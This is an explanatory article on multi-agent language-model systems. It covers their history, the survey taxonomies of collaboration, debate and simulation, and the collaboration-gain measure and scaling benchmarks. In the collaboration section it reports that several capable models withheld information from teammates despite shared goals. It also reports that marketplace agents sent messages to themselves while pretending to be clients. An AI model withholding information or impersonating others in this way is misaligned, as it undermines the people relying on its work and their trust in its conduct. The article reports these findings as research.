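# Collaboration, debate and simulation in multi-agent language-model systems: how they differ and how each is evaluated

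## Groups of language-model agents and three reasons for building them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Since about 2023, researchers have been connecting several LLMs so that they exchange messages, for different reasons. Some want to complete a task, such as writing a computer program. Some want a more reliable answer to a question and hope that debate between models will expose mistakes. Others want to see how a population of models behaves when left to interact, often as a stand-in for a population of people. The software is similar in all three cases, and a reader may not be able to tell from a transcript which kind of study produced it.

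### From model to agent

*Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes a language model as stateless, because it retains nothing beyond what the caller puts back into the next prompt, and stochastic, because it samples a new answer on every call. An *LLM agent* is a large language model that surrounding code, usually called the harness, runs in a loop so that it can receive messages, keep a memory and act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome, and does not count a system without such a loop as an agent.

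Suppose the job is to fix a fault in a program. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, the recent history and a few stored notes, and adds a list of tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a file search or a test runner. The model replies with text that names a tool and its input. The harness checks that the call is permitted, runs the tool, appends the result to the history and calls the model again. Memory is therefore text that the harness stores and can include in a prompt. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish short-term memory, which holds the context of the current task, from long-term memory, which carries experience from one task to another. If the harness leaves a note out of the prompt, the model has to work out that information from scratch.

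*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, treats an agent as a model plus a harness. The model part can consist of several models, and the harness chooses among them at each step. Two agents with the same model but different harnesses can perform very differently, so a comparison between "one agent" and "five agents" means little unless the researchers report which harness each side used.

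A *persona* is the character, background or role that a prompt gives an agent. It can be as short as "you are the tester" or as long as a page of biography. *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, a 2024 paper by Guo, Chen and colleagues, identifies three ways of producing personas: designers write them by hand, a model generates them, or researchers derive them from existing datasets. A persona changes the text that the model receives but not the model itself. Agents don't need personas to be distinct. Reid and colleagues point out that two running copies of one specification are separate agents because each has its own context.

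Words such as "plan" and "argue" need some care when applied to language-model agents. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it. They do not claim that the agent understands or intends anything, and the same applies to agents that persuade, cooperate or give in.

### From agents to a system

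A *multi-agent system* consists of two or more LLM agents that can affect one another by exchanging messages or acting in a shared environment. They can communicate through messages in plain English, structured requests from one program to another, or a folder that all the agents read and write. The environment can be simulated, such as a game or a code interpreter, or physical, with robots in it. Some systems have no environment, and the agents only exchange messages.

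Five agents that answer the same question without communicating are not a multi-agent system in this sense, but they are a useful comparison. Their answers may differ because the model samples them. A *majority vote* takes the most frequent of several independently sampled answers.

*Topology* is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. Researchers draw it as a graph, with a node for each agent and a line for each channel. With five agents, the graph has ten lines if they can all message each other directly, and four if every message passes through one of them acting as coordinator. Besides these decentralised and centralised patterns, Guo and colleagues describe layered systems, where agents talk mainly to those in adjacent layers, and shared message pools, where agents post messages and subscribe to the ones relevant to their role.

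Communication between agents takes computation, which is usually measured against a *token budget*, the total number of tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes) that a system may use on a task. Exchanging answers uses more tokens than the number of agents suggests. Suppose five agents each write a 400-token answer, for a total of 2,000 tokens. Each agent then reads all five answers, including its own because the model has kept no memory of it, and writes a revised one. This adds 10,000 tokens of reading and 2,000 of writing. With the same 14,000 tokens, a researcher could have collected 35 independent answers and taken a majority vote. The true number is somewhat lower, because this count leaves out the tokens for the question itself and because reading usually takes less computation than writing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues,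 2026) warns that when a group does better, the cause may be the collaboration, the coordination protocol, the wording of the role prompts, or the extra computation that several agents use.

The last ingredient is the *payoff structure*, which determines who gains from which outcome. With a common payoff, all the agents gain or lose together. In a zero-sum structure, one agent's gain is another's loss. A mixed structure combines the two, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, yet each has an incentive to defect. The payoff structure affects what a researcher can infer from a bad outcome. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that in a game of pure cooperation no agent has a reason to defect, so a failure to cooperate shows a lack of coordination ability. In a mixed game, the agent may have coordinated badly or may have competently followed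 its own incentive.

Multi-agent systems are still more common in research than in ordinary business. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies and found that, as of mid-2026, few deliberately connected agents to each other. The main exception was coding tools, where a lead agent starts several workers and gives each part of the job. Some customer-service systems pass a query from a routing agent to a specialist, but often only one agent is active at a time, so these systems provide little evidence of how agents affect each other.

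### Three kinds of study, and one lake

In *collaboration*, several agents work toward one shared goal, and researchers judge the group by how well it meets that goal. *Debate* starts from a question and comes in two forms. In *aggregated debate*, agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and then a vote or consensus combines their answers. In *adversarial debate*, agents argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In a *multi-agent simulation*, agents interact, and the result is the group's behaviour.

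An invented example shows how similar these can be. Five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tonnes of fish and starts full. Each month the agents take a catch, and then the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tonnes. If the agents take 30 tonnes in total, 70 remain, and the lake is full again by the next month. If they take 80, the remaining 20 grow to only 40. If they take everything, the lake stays empty permanently.

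Researchers can turn this into a collaboration by telling all five agents that only the total catch over a year counts. Because the agents share this payoff, it doesn't matter whose boat brings in the fish, and they can divide the work. One might track the stock while another checks the arithmetic of a twelve-month plan, and in principle a single boat could do all the fishing.

In a debate, the agents answer a question about the lake instead of fishing in it. The researchers ask for the largest catch, the same for each agent, that the five can take every month and still find the lake full the next month. Each agent writes down a figure with its reasons, reads the other four agents' answers, and revises its own over a few rounds. The agents then vote on the group's answer. The doubling rule determines the correct figure, so the researchers can work it out before the run begins. In the adversarial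 version, two agents defend rival figures in a zero-sum contest, and a third reads the exchange and picks a winner.

In the simulation, the researchers observe the agents without asking them for anything. They tell each agent that it keeps what it catches and let the agents talk once a month. They may also give each agent a persona, such as a fisher in debt or a newcomer to the village. The payoffs are mixed because each agent gains by taking more this month, but all of them lose if the lake runs dry. These payoffs exist only as a rule in the prompt and a number in the log. Agents can affect each other without exchanging a word, because an agent that finds the lake half empty has evidence of what the others took. If all five agents kept to a quota after some months, and that quota was in none of their prompts, this would be *emergent behaviour*, a group-level pattern that arises from interaction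 and that no one wrote into any agent's instructions.

All these runs can use the same model, harness and topology. They differ in a few sentences of the prompt and in what the researchers record at the end, so an empty lake counts as a failure in one run and as data in another.

### Older roots

Computer scientists were building groups of cooperating programs long before language models. In 1981, Davis and Smith's *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* described decentralised, loosely coupled collections of problem solvers that cooperate to solve problems. No single solver has enough information to finish the job, none controls the rest, and each spends most of its time computing rather than communicating. In their framework, the contract net, a node with a task to assign negotiates with nodes that might be able to do it, and they reach an agreement resembling a contract.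 Davis and Smith tried the framework on a simulated network of sensors that had to map traffic across a wide area.

Davis and Smith described the payoff structure explicitly, though they did not use the term. They assumed one task for the whole system and machines "perfectly willing to accommodate one another". They contrasted this with computer networks in which cooperation is a compromise between competing demands. By 1989 the field had a settled name, and Durfee, Lesser and Corkill, in *Trends in Cooperative Distributed Problem Solving*, described the field as the study of how a network of solvers can handle problems that none of them could solve alone. Today's collaborating LLM agents descend fairly directly from this work.

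Marvin Minsky's "society of mind", a theory of how a single mind works, is a more doubtful ancestor of debate. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the theory to conversations between Minsky and Seymour Papert at MIT in the early 1970s. They had built a robot that copied structures made of children's blocks, and had found that even this task needed more than one method. Minsky concluded that a mind is a large collection of specialised processes, which he called agents. In the *Prologue* to his 1986 book, he proposes to build a mind "from many little parts, each mindless by itself".

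Van Duijn and colleagues note that several groups that have had language models criticise one another's answers invoke Minsky's phrase, but these models bear little resemblance to Minsky's agents. His agents are about the size of a subroutine, and he and Papert thought them too simple to understand the languages of most other agents, so they could hardly have held a debate. Singh cautions against picturing them as a human community, because people are general-purpose and these agents are highly specialised. LLM agents are general-purpose and can talk, as people do. The debate researchers mostly took from Minsky the idea that many parts might do better than one.

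Simulation comes from social science. *On agent-based modeling and computational social science* traces agent-based models of society back to Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, and *Aging effects in Schelling segregation model* explains how it works. Agents of two colours are placed at random on a chessboard, leaving some squares free. An agent is dissatisfied if more than half of its eight nearest neighbours have the other colour, and dissatisfied agents move to free squares that suit them. The board separates into blocks of one colour, even when each agent has only a mild preference for its own kind. Schelling moved pawns by hand. The agents had no task to complete, and the result of the model was the pattern they formed. Later models ran on computers, but their agents often still followed simple "if-then" rules, as *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*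 notes, and many social scientists doubted that such rules could represent people.

These engineering and scientific traditions shared a word but little else. *Multi-Agent Systems and Simulation*, a survey written from the engineers' side, separates systems that do a job in the world, such as managing a supply chain or a team of robots, from "artificial laboratories" for testing theories. A workshop in Paris in July 1998 aimed to introduce the two groups to each other. The *Preface* to its fifteen papers describes multi-agent researchers and the social scientists who wanted to use their tools as two developing communities.

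The engineers and modellers who worked with agents did not merge into one community. Niazi and Hussain (2011), in *Agent-based computing from multi-agent systems to agent-based Models*, analysed 1,064 journal articles published between 1990 and 2010 and concluded that the communities in the field at times had perhaps nothing in common except the notion of an agent. The engineers' goal was to design agents, which they tested in simulation before deployment, while the modellers designed agents to build simulations that might explain some larger pattern. The central journals divided along similar lines, with *Artificial Intelligence* on the engineers' side and *Ecological Modelling* and *Econometrica* on the modellers'.

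Their data also contain some evidence of contact between the two clusters. About 95% of the papers and references in their citation network belong to a single connected component, and one ecological modelling paper appears as a turning point between the clusters. This is weak evidence of a shared field, because a few citations can connect two large literatures that otherwise don't cite each other.

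Both traditions can now build their agents from language models. Engineers once had to write bidding protocols, and social scientists had to write rules for when a pawn moves. Both can now write prompts in ordinary language instead, often for the same model. One tradition can also build on the other's systems. CAMEL is a framework in which two LLM agents with complementary roles work through a task such as writing code. van Duijn and colleagues report that CAMEL also became the foundation of OASIS, a simulator of social media platforms with up to a million agents, which researchers use to study how rumours spread and how groups polarise.

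## How published surveys divide the field and where they disagree

Researchers who survey this literature disagree about how to divide it. Three systems from 2023 make the disagreement easier to follow. Yilun Du and colleagues built an aggregated debate, in which several models answer the same question, criticise one another's reasoning over a few rounds and converge on an answer. MAD (multi-agent debate), by Tian Liang and colleagues, is an adversarial debate in which two agents argue opposite sides and a judge decides. MetaGPT is a simulated software company whose agents have roles such as product manager, architect and engineer.

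Between them, five surveys classify these three systems under problem solving, cooperation, competition and the simulation of human society. Some of this variation is real disagreement, but more of it arises because the surveys address different questions.

### What the researchers want from the group

The broadest division is by purpose. Guo and colleagues split applications into problem solving and world simulation. Problem-solving systems are meant to pool specialised expertise, and they include software teams, groups of robots, teams for laboratory science, and debates over exam-style questions. World simulation relies on language models' ability to play roles and covers societies, games, markets, the spread of disease and several other subjects. Du's debate method and MetaGPT both fall under problem solving.

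Guo and colleagues also record how each system's agents communicate. Cooperative agents exchange information to reach a shared goal, debating agents defend their own views and criticise others' views, and competitive agents pursue goals that may conflict. In this scheme, Du's system counts as debate and MetaGPT as cooperative.

These labels don't match the split by purpose. Debate also appears among the simulations, for example in a system meant to improve financial trading, which sounds more like a task than a simulation. The party game Werewolf has all three labels. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to find them through discussion and votes. The werewolves cooperate with one another, everyone argues about whom to suspect, and the two sides want opposite outcomes.

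The communication labels also suit problem-solving better than simulation. In Guo and colleagues' table, all eleven problem-solving entries have a label. Seven of the twenty simulation entries, including all five on society, have a dash instead, which means that the original work did not specify a style. One would expect this if the agents in a simulated town have no single way of dealing with each other.

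Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-based Multi-Agent System*, also sort by purpose. They collected 125 papers and divided the applications into solving tasks, simulating scenarios and evaluating agents. The evaluation category has no counterpart in the scheme of Guo and colleagues. In this category, researchers put a model into an auction or a game with other agents to measure that model's abilities rather than the group's. Such a test changes from run to run, so it is harder for the answers to leak into a model's training data.

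Chen and colleagues place both MAD and MetaGPT under task solving, with MAD in a subcategory for agents that vote or debate toward one goal. Under task solving, they also cite Du's debate as evidence that collaboration between agents improves performance, so in their usage a debate can be a collaboration.

The categories overlap, though. In ChatEval, agents with roles such as critic and scientist debate the quality of a piece of text. Chen and colleagues classify it under the evaluation of agents, although its agents do the evaluating. Guo and colleagues list it as a problem-solving debate. The game Werewolf appears in all three of Chen and colleagues' categories. They give its win rate as a measure of task performance, include the game among social simulations, and cite work on leadership in it as a way to evaluate agents.

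Their examples of how to score task-solving systems include Stanford Town, a simulation of 25 agents living in a small American town, in which people rank the quality of the agents' behaviour. So authors who sort systems by purpose can still mix those purposes when they discuss metrics.

### Who gains from which outcome

A different approach is to look at how the agents' objectives relate. Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, distinguish cooperation, competition and "coopetition", a mixture of the two. They also attempt a formal definition. Write oᵢ for the objective of agent i and O for the collective objective. In cooperation, the agents align their objectives with a shared goal, and O is the union of the individual ones:

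O = o₁ ∪ o₂ ∪ … ∪ oₙ

In competition, the objectives in O all differ, so oᵢ ≠ oⱼ for every pair of agents. Coopetition has no formula. Its main example is a negotiation in which the parties value things differently and can trade concessions until both are better off.

The formulas distinguish cooperation from competition less well than the surrounding text does. Any collection of objectives has a union, so the formula for cooperation rules out very little. The formula for competition requires only that oᵢ differs from oⱼ, but the important question is whether one agent's success comes at another's expense. MetaGPT's product manager and engineer have different objectives and so meet the condition for competition, yet Tran and colleagues reasonably classify MetaGPT as cooperation.

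Tran and colleagues also use "collaboration" as an umbrella term that includes competition, which can confuse readers. They count a majority vote as a simple form of collaboration, even though the voters need not exchange messages. They classify as coopetition the mixture-of-experts design, in which expert models compete to contribute to an output and a gating mechanism selects among them.

More usefully, the same survey classifies the channels between agents, since one system can contain channels of several types. This explains why a summary table lists MAD under competition while the text describes it as a hybrid, in which the two debaters compete with each other and the judge cooperates with both. Tran and colleagues do not assign Du's debate a type and list it only by its communication structure, as decentralised in one row of a table and hierarchical in another.

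Yan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Self-Talk*, use nearly the same three types but split cooperation into direct cooperation and cooperation through debate. They put Du's system in the second group because its agents challenge each other's reasoning to reach a more accurate answer together. But they put Agent4Debate, which competes against human debaters, under competition, and TED, a debate system for detecting fake news, under mixed goals.

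Whether debate is cooperation or competition depends on whose goal one considers, because the word "debate" describes how the agents talk but not what each is trying to achieve. MAD is designed to produce a correct answer, and both debaters and the judge serve that purpose, but its prompts tell each debater to oppose the other. Tran and colleagues note that competition can serve a collective goal, and they give debate as an example. Du's debate is easier to classify, because no agent is told to win and none gains when another is wrong.

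A stranger choice in Yan and colleagues' table is to list cooperation as the goal of GovSim, a simulation in which agents draw on a common resource. The study's title, *Cooperate or Collapse*, suggests that the researchers wanted to know whether the agents would cooperate, and building cooperation in as a shared goal would have left much less to find out. The table also lists Generative Agents, the study behind Stanford Town, under cooperation, although its agents have no single job to do and instead form friendships and organise their own activities.

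### Software teams as simulations

The largest disagreement comes from a survey that approaches the field from simulation. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) classifies both MAD and MetaGPT as simulations of cooperation. Nine systems in its table share the description "cooperative task solving", including ChatEval and ChatDev, which, like MetaGPT, is a software company made of agents. Gao, Lan and colleagues reason that agents with distinct roles can mimic how people cooperate. They count MetaGPT as a model of a human company because it has the same job titles and order of work.

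This is a very broad use of the word "simulation". One of the nine systems, Solo Performance Prompting, has a single language model play several personas, so the cooperation it is supposed to simulate happens within one agent.

The evidence doesn't fit the label very well either. Gao and colleagues' basic method for evaluating a simulation is to compare its output with data about people. Researchers can check whether an agent's next action matches a person's, or whether the whole population shows a pattern known from the real world. But Gao and colleagues mostly report that the cooperative systems do their tasks well. One classifies the stance of social media posts more accurately than earlier methods, and Solo Performance Prompting beats standard prompting on logic puzzles. Such results don't show that the agents behave like people, since a group of agents could write excellent software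 while working together in ways that no human team does.

The same survey contains a better example of a problem-solving group that also works as a simulation. Zhang and colleagues gave agents easy-going or overconfident personalities, put them in groups of three, and had the groups solve mathematical problems using eight collaboration strategies. They found that strategies that opened with a debate did better than those that relied on agents reflecting on their own memory. Gao and colleagues place the study under social dynamics and emphasise that the agents showed conformity, as people in groups do. The group's behaviour was at least part of what the researchers reported, whereas a user of MetaGPT mostly wants a working program.

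*From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses "simulation" just as broadly and divides it into three types. In individual simulation, a model imitates one person or a demographic group and does not interact with other agents. In scenario simulation, a small group of agents works toward a goal in a specific setting, such as software development, question answering or the review of scientific papers. A team of agents that writes software therefore counts as a simulation, even if nobody is using it to study human programmers. Society simulation covers larger and more varied populations, and generally represents each individual in less detail as the population grows.

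Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, define social simulation much more narrowly. The definition matters to them because they ask how much evidence a simulated pattern needs before it can support a claim about society. They exclude some neighbouring work to focus on collective human behaviour. Their definition has three levels: individual agents must be human-like, they must interact in a shared social environment, and the interaction must produce a collective human outcome.

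Each requirement seems to exclude some systems. A model that answers a survey in the voice of a 50-year-old voter is human-like but doesn't interact with anyone, so individual simulation in Mou and colleagues' sense fails the second requirement. MetaGPT's agents have human job titles and do interact, but they produce code, which is hard to describe as a collective human outcome. Du's debate arguably fails the first requirement, since its agents are meant to answer questions rather than represent any particular kind of person.

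A system with a clear goal can still count as a simulation under this definition. Ye and colleagues include simulations with fixed incentives or payoffs, such as negotiations and financial markets, where the collective outcome results from many strategic decisions. They contrast these with open-ended simulations, where agents share no single task or payoff structure and patterns such as echo chambers or social norms arise from less structured interaction. A trader in a simulated market may have as definite a goal as an engineer in MetaGPT, but the two systems differ in what researchers study afterwards.

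### How much the researcher scripts

Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish role-based from emergent interaction, which adds the researcher's degree of control as another criterion. In role-based interaction, the researcher decides in advance what each agent does and often what it passes to which other agents. In emergent interaction, the researcher sets up the agents and their environment, then mostly observes what develops. Emergent interaction is hard to benchmark because a benchmark needs a score defined before the run. If a simulated town develops its own custom, the researcher first has to notice and describe it, and then has no correct custom to compare it with.

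MetaGPT is role-based, since its designers wrote the job descriptions and the procedure. Du's debate is a little harder to place. Its agents have no distinct jobs, but the researchers choose the question and the number of rounds, so the group has little left to organise. It is closer to MetaGPT than to a simulated town in how it is controlled.

Some systems fall between role-based and emergent interaction. AgentVerse, which Gao and colleagues also list as cooperative task solving, recruits expert agents for each problem and adjusts the group after evaluating progress. The goal is still to solve the problem, but the designers don't write all the roles themselves.

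Control doesn't correspond closely to the other criteria. The book by van Duijn and colleagues discusses strategic interaction in its role-based chapter, which therefore covers both agents with conflicting interests and agents with a shared task. The book's higher-level division is between agents that assist people and agents that interact with one another. The second group includes both agents that perform tasks and agents that take part in simulations of human behaviour, so the distinction between tasks and simulation, which Guo and colleagues make first, is a subdivision in this book.

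### Three systems in five surveys

The table shows where each survey places the three systems. It omits Van Duijn et al., Mou et al., and Ye et al. because they are relevant here for the criteria they use.

| Survey | Du's debate | MAD | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Problem solving; debate | Not in their table | Problem solving; cooperative |
| Gao and colleagues | Not cited | Simulation of cooperation | Simulation of cooperation |
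| Chen and colleagues | Task solving | Task solving; collective decision-making | Task solving |
| Tran and colleagues | Communication structure only | Competition, or a hybrid once the judge is included | Cooperation |
| Yan and colleagues | Cooperation through debate | Not cited | Cooperation |

The surveys disagree least about MetaGPT. Four of the five classify it as cooperation or as task solving, and these labels are compatible because cooperation describes how the agents' goals relate, while task solving describes what the system is for. Gao and colleagues also see cooperation in MetaGPT, but they treat that cooperation as what the system simulates. This disagreement is substantive because their view implies that researchers should compare MetaGPT with real software teams.

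The labels "competition" and "collective decision-making" for MAD differ mostly because the first describes the debaters and the second describes the whole system. Of the surveys in the table, only that of Chen and colleagues places all three systems by the same criterion, and it puts them all in one category. That category therefore does not distinguish an aggregated debate, an adversarial debate and a software team. Tran and colleagues mention all three systems but give Du's debate no type, and each of the other three surveys has no entry for one of the debates.

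### Why the criteria cut across one another

The surveys divide the field by at least four criteria: purpose, payoffs, control and communication style. Knowing how a system is classified by one criterion usually tells you little about the others, because each describes something different. Purpose describes the study, and two research groups could run identical software for different purposes. Payoffs depend on the rules of the task or the goals in the prompts. Control is how much the prompts and the surrounding code settle before the run begins. Communication style describes the messages and can change partway through a conversation.

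Surveys sometimes give the same study different labels that are both correct. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, two agents manage rival restaurants and compete for 50 customers. Tran and colleagues classify it as competition, and Gao and colleagues as the simulation of a market. Both labels fit because the rules set the restaurants against each other and the researchers wanted to see what kind of market would result. Among other results, one restaurant became more and more popular while the other was left with few customers. The researchers treated this imbalance as a finding, though in a collaboration it would be a failure to divide the work.

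The choice of criterion can also change how authors judge what the agents did. In 2023 Nascimento and colleagues built a small online book marketplace out of language-model agents. Gao and colleagues class it as a market simulation and call the haggling between buyers and sellers an interesting phenomenon. Tran and colleagues list it under cooperation, and their example of how cooperation can go wrong is that agents sent messages to themselves while pretending to be clients. That is surely a fault if the goal is to sell books, but someone studying how such agents behave in a market might find it the most interesting result.

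The common labels mix these criteria. "Collaboration" usually refers to payoffs, "debate" to a style of communication, and "simulation" to a purpose, so all three can apply to one system. For example, if the fishers in a simulated village all want to save their lake but argue at a meeting about how large the quota should be, they are collaborating and debating within a simulation.

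## Collaboration toward a shared goal

The fishers who all want to save their lake are collaborating because they have a common payoff. Economists and computer scientists have formalized this condition. Philosophers have proposed a stricter one, which many systems of language-model agents would not meet.

### A common payoff

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied such groups in their theory of teams, set out in a 1972 book. The members of a team share interests but have different information. They have no conflicts to settle, so the problem is to decide who should observe what, who should report to whom, and how each member should act on what it knows. For instance, if one fishing boat can measure the stock, the team has to decide whether the other four should wait for its report before they set out.

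Computer scientists use a version that unfolds over time, called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. The world is in some state s that no agent sees in full. At each step, every agent i receives its own observation and chooses an action aᵢ based on what it has observed so far. The actions together influence the next state, and the group receives a single reward:

R(s, a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

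Here R has no agent index because the agents have a common payoff. In a mixed or competitive game, each agent would have its own reward function Rᵢ. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in the early 2000s that even with a shared reward and only two agents, no efficient general method can find the best joint plan.

Language-model agents usually receive no reward while they run, and they may not act on the shared goal in their prompts. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* gave eight models the same instructions to maximise the group's revenue, in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group performance, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. The researchers automated one side of the communication to distinguish agents that could not do the task from agents that failed to share. Several capable models withheld information even though they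 gained nothing by it. Small incentives for sharing improved these models' results, while an explicit protocol roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence.

These groups still count as collaborations, though bad ones. If the definition required agents to cooperate well, a group that failed through a lack of cooperation would not count as a collaboration.

### The stricter test of joint intention

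Philosophers usually require more than a common payoff for people to count as acting together. In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), Michael Bratman considers two people who paint a house together. Each must intend that the two of them paint it through compatible plans, so one can't insist on red while the other insists on blue. Each must also respond to what the other does and be ready to help, and all this must be common knowledge between them.

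The AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque give a related account in *Teamwork* (1991). They define a joint commitment partly by what it takes to give one up. A team member who finds that the goal is impossible has to tell the others before stopping, while someone acting alone can just stop. On their account, drivers in a convoy are driving together, but drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they coordinate by obeying the same signals.

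Suppose a pipeline has one agent that writes a specification, another that writes code from it and a third that tests the code. Each agent's prompt describes only its own subtask. If the researchers score only the finished program, the pipeline passes the payoff test. It also fits team theory fairly well, since an organiser can work out each member's rule of action in advance and a member can follow the rule without knowing its purpose.

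The same pipeline fails both versions of the stricter test. The coder's prompt contains no goal for the program as a whole and may not mention that a tester exists. If the specification is impossible to implement, the coder has no way to report the problem to another agent. Even if "intention" only means a goal in the agent's context that steers what it does, the coder's context contains no joint goal, so the pipeline fails regardless of whether a language model can really intend anything.

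The payoff test is more useful for classifying systems because anyone can apply it by checking the prompts and the scoring rule. Joint intention is more useful to a designer, who can, for example, write Cohen and Levesque's duty to report into the prompts. When agents don't carry out that duty, their team can miss a correct answer.

### Pipelines, orchestrators and peers

The best-known role pipeline is MetaGPT, whose agents pass structured documents from one role to the next in a fixed order. *AgentRadio* (Ren, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports that MetaGPT turned a one-line request into working software, set records on two collections of short programming problems, and improved with every role its designers added. Such pipelines ran code only near the end, so the agents did most of their work without feedback from a running program.

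Coding agents then moved away from this design. SWE-agent put a single model in a loop with tools for searching and editing a repository. Current harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code give one agent full use of the command line. MetaGPT is now mainly of historical interest as a way to write software, although many newer systems still pass work between roles.

An *orchestrator* is an agent that divides a job, assigns the parts to workers and combines their results. The workers needn't know about each other. Ren and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that an orchestrator with parallel workers beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test of research tasks, and that much of the gain came from the extra tokens the workers could use. That system waits for a whole batch of workers to finish and can't redirect one partway through, so a worker continues even if another's findings have made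 its assignment pointless.

In a peer-to-peer team, agents message each other directly. AgentRadio, built by Ren and colleagues, connects four Claude Code agents to answer a hard question about a large codebase. Each agent first explores the code alone. The agents then pool their findings and negotiate how to divide the question until all four approve the plan. As they work, a background process in each agent's harness watches for messages and shows them to the agent between steps, so it never has to stop working to check for them. The prompts tell agents to post at once when they find something that affects a teammate, contradicts the plan or blocks an approach. Finally, the agents review one another's findings, and one drafts an answer that all four must approve.

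This is much closer to joint intention than a pipeline is, because every agent has the whole question in its context, has approved the plan and has instructions to report dead ends.

### Collaboration gain

However researchers organise a team, it may beat one agent simply because it uses more computation. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose a measure that removes this advantage. *Collaboration gain*, written Γ (the Greek capital gamma), is the team's performance divided by that of the best single agent with the same total budget:

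Γ = Φ_M / Φ_S

Φ_M is the score of the multi-agent system and Φ_S is that of the single agent. A value above 1 means that organising the agents as a team raised the score above what a single agent achieved with the same resources.

Suppose one agent solves 40% of a set of tasks, and a team of four solves 52% using four times as many tokens. That is a 30% improvement (52/40 = 1.30), but it includes the effect of the extra tokens. When one agent gets the team's whole budget and spends it on longer reasoning and checking its work, it solves 50%, so Γ is 52/50 = 1.04. Of the team's 12-point gain, 10 points came from the budget and 2 from the collaboration. On 100 tasks, 2 points is a difference of two tasks, which another run could easily reverse. Fan and colleagues accept a gain only if it is statistically significant and persists.

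The hard part is finding the best single agent. Fan and colleagues want it to use the strongest model in the team, and they vary the baseline with the task:

- If results add up, as in tracking many targets, they split the budget among agents that work separately and sum the results.
- If the score is the share of a problem set solved, they let one agent make repeated attempts and count every problem that at least one attempt solves.
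- If the task needs one coherent product, such as a plan or a program, they let one agent spend the whole budget on deeper reasoning.

The rule for problem sets is demanding, because a correct attempt is useful only if someone can recognise it. A team that delivers one answer per problem could lose to many attempts that include a correct one, even if no user could tell which it was.

Because Γ is a ratio, it can also mislead when the single agent's score is very high or very low. If the single agent scores 90%, a perfect team gets a Γ of only 1.11. If the single agent scores 5%, a team that scores 10% gets 2.0, although it solves just five more tasks in every hundred. Researchers should therefore report both scores along with the ratio.

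Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, shows that the apparent benefit of dividing work among agents can depend on the baseline. One agent checked credit memos against six requirements, while a team of three checked two requirements each, without exchanging messages. On the three models whose single agent missed some defects, the team caught 8 to 10 percentage points more of the defects that came with an explanation. But in an exploratory comparison, Liu ran the single agent three times and flagged everything that any run had flagged. This beat the team on at least two of the models in balanced accuracy, which also counts false alarms.

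*MASTraceBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "collaboration gain" differently, to mean the team's score minus the single agent's without matching their budgets. In the example above, that would be 12 points. The paper also scores each agent's first proposal, its last one and the team's final answer on six tasks. The final answer rarely beat the best first proposal. Interaction mostly improved weak proposals, bringing them closer to the strongest one, which sometimes got worse. So these teams gained mainly by keeping and spreading a good answer that one agent already had.

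### What 260 configurations showed

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares teams of agents with single agents. It tests nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, all of which require many steps of interaction with tools or an environment. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and architecture.

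The researchers compared a single agent with four multi-agent architectures. *Independent* agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. *Centralised* agents report to an orchestrator. *Decentralised* agents all message one another over several rounds. *Hybrid* teams have an orchestrator but also allow some direct messages between workers. The researchers kept prompts and tools the same throughout and matched the computing budgets.

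The table gives average success rates, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, 63.1% (+80.8%) | Independent (+57%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on the web) | 31.8% | Decentralised, 34.7% (+9.2%) | Independent (−35%) |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | Decentralised, 66.4% (+5.6%) | Independent (−11%) |
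| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, 35.0% (+1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8% (−19.2%) |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | Hybrid, 51.1% (−2.1%) | Independent, 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, 34.6% (−39.1%) | Independent, 17.0% (−70.0%) |

The average change across all benchmarks and team architectures was −0.3%, but the results varied enormously. The tasks help explain the extremes. In the financial benchmark, one worker can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent tended to work through the sources one after another and covered less ground.

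PlanCraft tasks have no comparable parts to divide among agents. A single agent can make a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary. Kim and colleagues gave the two benchmarks almost the same complexity score, 0.41 for finance and 0.42 for PlanCraft, so complexity alone can't explain the opposite results. Whether the steps depend on each other matters more.

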